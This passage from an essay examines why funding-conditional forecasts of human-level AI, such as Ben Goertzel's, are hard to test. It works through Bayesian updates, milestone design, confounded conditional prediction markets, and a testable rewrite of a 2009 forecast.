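A simple calculation shows how little anyone learns when the money doesn't come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a supporter is 80 per cent sure a design is adequate, meaning good enough to lead to AGI. With funding, an adequate design has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years, and an inadequate one has a 5 per cent chance, perhaps because the team finds something better. Without funding, the chances are 3 per cent for an adequate design and 1 per cent for an inadequate one.

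If somebody pays and the decade ends in failure, the supporter should use Bayes' rule, which tells you how far new evidence should change a probability. You multiply the starting probability of each possibility by the chance of the observed result if it is true, and then see what share of the total each one has. An adequate design fails 10 per cent of the time and an inadequate one 95 per cent of the time, so:

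chance that the design is adequate = (0.80 × 0.10) / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.08 / 0.27 ≈ 30 per cent

The supporter should now think that the design is probably inadequate. If nobody pays, the two kinds of design fail 97 and 99 per cent of the time:

(0.80 × 0.97) / (0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 0.776 / 0.974 ≈ 79.7 per cent

After ten years without the money or human-level AI, the supporter has rightly lost about a third of a percentage point of confidence. At this rate, that confidence would take 68 unfunded decades, or nearly 700 years, to fall to 50 per cent.

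The sceptics learn just as little. Someone who starts out 10 per cent sure that the design is adequate is still 9.8 per cent sure after a decade without funding. Both sides could therefore be reasonable and never come closer to agreeing, which may be why Goertzel and his critics were still having much the same argument in 2020 as in 2008.

OpenCog's funding was somewhere in between, since it had several paid programmers for about six years. If that gave an adequate design a 30 per cent chance of success and an inadequate one 2 per cent, failure would lower the supporter's confidence that the design was adequate from 80 per cent to 74. That drop is small, but it is about 18 times as large as the drop after a decade with no money.

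All these figures depend on the invented chances, and a supporter can protect a favourite design by adjusting them. A supporter who decides after a funded failure that even an adequate design had only a 20 per cent chance with funding would stay about 77 per cent confident in the design. The calculation is an honest test only if the supporter writes the chances down beforehand. Goertzel did part of this by giving 80 per cent, but he didn't say how likely he thought success would be if his design was wrong.

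An untested forecast also makes it harder for the forecaster to improve. Armstrong and colleagues summarise research showing that experts do much better when they get quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters get it every day, but AI forecasters get hardly any. In a collection of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts disagreed with each other about as much as amateurs did, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet arrived. Goertzel made funding-conditional forecasts for years and learned very little from them about his own judgement.

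### Milestones and the price of a test

In 2008 Goertzel put the price of a proper test at $10 million a year for a decade. The total of $100 million is four times what he asked for in 2010. His lower figure of $1.5 million a year depended partly on luck, so if a funder paid it and the project failed, the funder would not know whether the cause was the design or bad luck. Much of the extra $8.5 million a year would go toward ruling out bad luck as the explanation.

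Few people would spend $100 million to find out whether a stranger's design works. Dated milestones could make the test cheaper, because the funder could stop early. Suppose an adequate design has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a milestone by the end of year three, and an inadequate one has a 30 per cent chance. If the team misses it, a supporter who was 80 per cent confident that the design was adequate should become 53 per cent confident. Three such misses, if otherwise unrelated, should lower that confidence to about 9 per cent. One failed decade would lower it only to 30 per cent, because a single final result can always be bad luck.

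Goertzel's warning that 40 per cent of a brain doesn't give 40 per cent of its abilities makes this harder. If a design's quality shows only when it is nearly finished, good and bad designs will do about equally well on the early milestones. Suppose an adequate design has a 35 per cent chance of reaching the first milestone and an inadequate one has a 30 per cent chance. A miss then lowers the supporter's confidence that the design is adequate only from 80 per cent to 79. So a forecaster who expects the parts to work only in combination should choose milestones that need several of them. For CogPrime, that could have meant a problem that its reasoning system and its program-evolving system could solve only together.

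Adams and colleagues tried to create milestones for the whole field. They described seven scenarios, ranging from a virtual preschool to a robot that makes coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and listed 14 areas of competence, such as memory, planning and social interaction. Some of their tasks are admirably specific. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves. When Sam comes back, the AI has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

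The milestones had no dates and were deliberately left in no fixed order. Researchers who build on logic tend to start with language and reasoning, while those who use neural networks tend to start with vision and movement, so any official order would have favoured one group. Leaving out the order and dates made sense for a field that couldn't agree on a method. But a single project knows what it intends to build first, so it doesn't have that reason to leave out dates.

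Adams and colleagues also suggested rough measures of progress. A system that did well in 25 per cent of the areas of competence, across several scenarios, would show interesting progress. At 50 per cent the progress would be very substantial, and at 90 per cent the builders could say they were almost there. They admitted that this was not a precise measure. It works only if the last 10 per cent is no harder than the rest, and nobody knew whether it was. They also worried that somebody could write a separate narrow program for each task and join them together. To prevent this, they proposed defining the tasks fairly broadly and choosing the particular preschool or textbook only at the time of the test.

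The coffee test has an outside judge, which most AGI plans lacked. A robot arrives at an ordinary home, finds the kitchen and makes coffee the way the householder likes it. The householder has agreed to the test but has no other connection with the robot's builders and no special knowledge of AI. Goertzel and Yu's draft for Hong Kong had dates, a price and a milestone for every year, but it let the developers decide whether they had reached each milestone. Voss still uses his company's own benchmarks. An outside judge would cost very little compared with the developers' salaries.

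### Bets that return the money

A bet on a conditional forecast can return everyone's stake if the condition fails. Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, explains how this works in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if human-level AI arrives within ten years, and the market cancels all trades unless somebody gives Goertzel $3 million a year. A buyer who pays 20 cents gets it back if nobody funds Goertzel. If somebody does, the buyer gets either $1 or nothing.

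The fair price of such a contract is the conditional probability, so Goertzel should have been willing to pay up to 80 cents, and a sceptic might have sold at 10. The bet would have shown how confident each was without waiting for a funder. But at 5 per cent interest, a dollar in ten years is worth only 61 cents today, so the market would have to pay interest on the stakes to keep both sides from losing out over the decade.

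A funder could learn from the price how likely success was in a world where Goertzel got the money, but not how much difference the money made. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, compares this with vitamin D. People with high levels of the vitamin are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they also tend to be richer and thinner and to smoke less, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

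Funding has the same problem, because funders try to pick winners. Imagine 100 AGI designs, half of them good and half poor:

| | 50 good designs | 50 poor designs |
|---|---|---|
| Number that get funding | 25 | 5 |
| Chance of success with funding | 60 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Chance of success without funding | 40 per cent | 5 per cent |

About 15 of the 30 funded designs succeed, or 51 per cent, compared with about 12 of the 70 others, or 17.5 per cent. Accurate markets would show these two prices, which are 33.5 percentage points apart. Funding accounts for only 10 of those points, because 32.5 designs would succeed on average if somebody funded all 100, and 22.5 if nobody funded any. The rest of the gap exists because funders mostly chose good designs.

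*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, gives an example in which the election result, which corresponds to the money here, has no effect on the outcome. Electing Hillary Clinton rather than Jeb Bush would not change the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States. Yet the risk is one in three given that Clinton wins and one in four given that Bush wins, and market prices would reflect those probabilities. Dynomight had made the same point in an earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation*, joking that people who read the blog are probably more charming than average, but not because they read it.

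Hanson, the economist who had doubted that a few big insights would be enough for AI, also invented the idea of governing by such markets. He wrote in 2013 that prices can mislead when the decision-maker knows something that the traders don't. But he rejected Dynomight's broader criticism, replying that traders will settle on whichever estimate wins the most bets, which is the one a decision-maker should want. He has a point if the funder knows no more than the traders do, because traders would learn nothing new about the design from the funder's choice, and the gap between the two prices would reflect only the real effect of the funding. But Goertzel's possible funders could visit him, watch demonstrations and ask their own experts, and they would have paid only if they liked what they found.

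Letting the market choose which design to fund creates another distortion. Dynomight describes a market in bets on two bent coins. Only the coin with the higher price is tossed, and bets on the other are refunded. You know that coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B either always lands heads or always lands tails, and you think there's a 59 per cent chance that it's heads. A bet on coin B is still worth more to you. If other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and you'll get your money back. If they discover that it always lands heads, you'll win. In the same way, traders might bid more for a mysterious AGI design than for a slightly better one that everybody understood. One commenter objected that this works only for bids too small to decide which coin is tossed, because a buyer whose bid decides the toss can't expect a refund.

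A foundation could solve the main problem by drawing lots to decide which teams to pay. The funded teams would then be no better on average than the others, and the two prices would differ only by the effect of the money. Without the bets, the foundation would need about 310 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 10-point effect in the example at the usual standard of statistical significance. Fitzgerald and colleagues found only 72 AGI projects worldwide in 2020. The bets would provide the traders' estimate before the draw, though it might be poor.

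### Rewriting a forecast from 2009

The forecast of 80 per cent within ten years, for about $3 million a year, is the easiest to repair, because Goertzel had already supplied a probability, a sum and a period. Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that somebody could prove wrong, without making it stronger or weaker to suit one side. The forecast could have read like this:

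| Part | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Money | One or more funders pay at least $3 million a year, in 2009 dollars, for ten years. None of it is for customers' products. |
| Start | The first payment arrives by the end of 2011. Otherwise the forecast is void. |
| Team | Goertzel directs the work, and the team builds on OpenCog. |
| Outcome | Within ten years of the first payment, one system learns at least 51 out of 100 office jobs, without reprogramming, and does each as well as a newly trained person. |
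| Choice of jobs | The judges draw the 100 jobs at random from a government list on the day of the test. |
| Judges | Goertzel picks one, a sceptic picks another, and those two pick a third. |
| Milestones | The system passes an intelligence test for three-year-olds by the end of the third year and one for five-year-olds by the end of the fifth. Goertzel gives a probability for each. |
| Early end | If the funders stop paying after a missed milestone, the forecast has failed. If they stop for any other reason, it is void. |
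| Probability | 80 per cent |

Some of these choices are debatable. The 2009 forecast didn't specify a design, and OpenCog is only the most likely candidate. The outcome is a version of Nilsson's test, which Goertzel and Arel accepted as a goal in a paper they wrote with Adams and colleagues. Nilsson meant all paid work, but the table leaves out manual jobs because AGI usually refers to intellectual tasks. The milestones come from Goertzel's $80 million proposal of 2013, so he might have wanted easier ones for a budget of $3 million a year.

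The rule for funding that ends early matters because funders tend to stop funding projects that are going badly. Suppose that 100 teams start with full funding, and that 40 would succeed and 60 would fail if the funding lasted ten years. If funders abandon 45 of the failing teams early and the forecasts for those teams become void, 55 teams remain, of which 40 succeed. A forecaster who gave each team an 80 per cent chance of success would then seem nearly right, because 73 per cent of the remaining teams succeeded, although the rate for all 100 teams was 40 per cent.

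Judges also need clear instructions, because the wording can decide the result. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, bettors have invented a rude word for someone who predicts events correctly but loses on a technicality in the rules. With AGI, a technicality could also make a bad forecast count as correct. If Goertzel had bet in 2013 that an AI would pass a Turing test by 2025, he could have claimed victory based on a five-minute chat with GPT-4.5, a model he considered nowhere near AGI.

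To show that the money mattered, Goertzel would have needed a second forecast with the same outcome, judges and ten-year period, but without the $3 million a year. The only figure he gave without the money was for twenty years. The two ten-year forecasts together would have shown how much of the 80 per cent he credited to the money, although only one of them could ever have been scored. Since nobody paid, the forecast with the money would have become void at the end of 2011. The forecast without it would have come due at the end of 2019, and he could not have blamed a miss on the lack of money.
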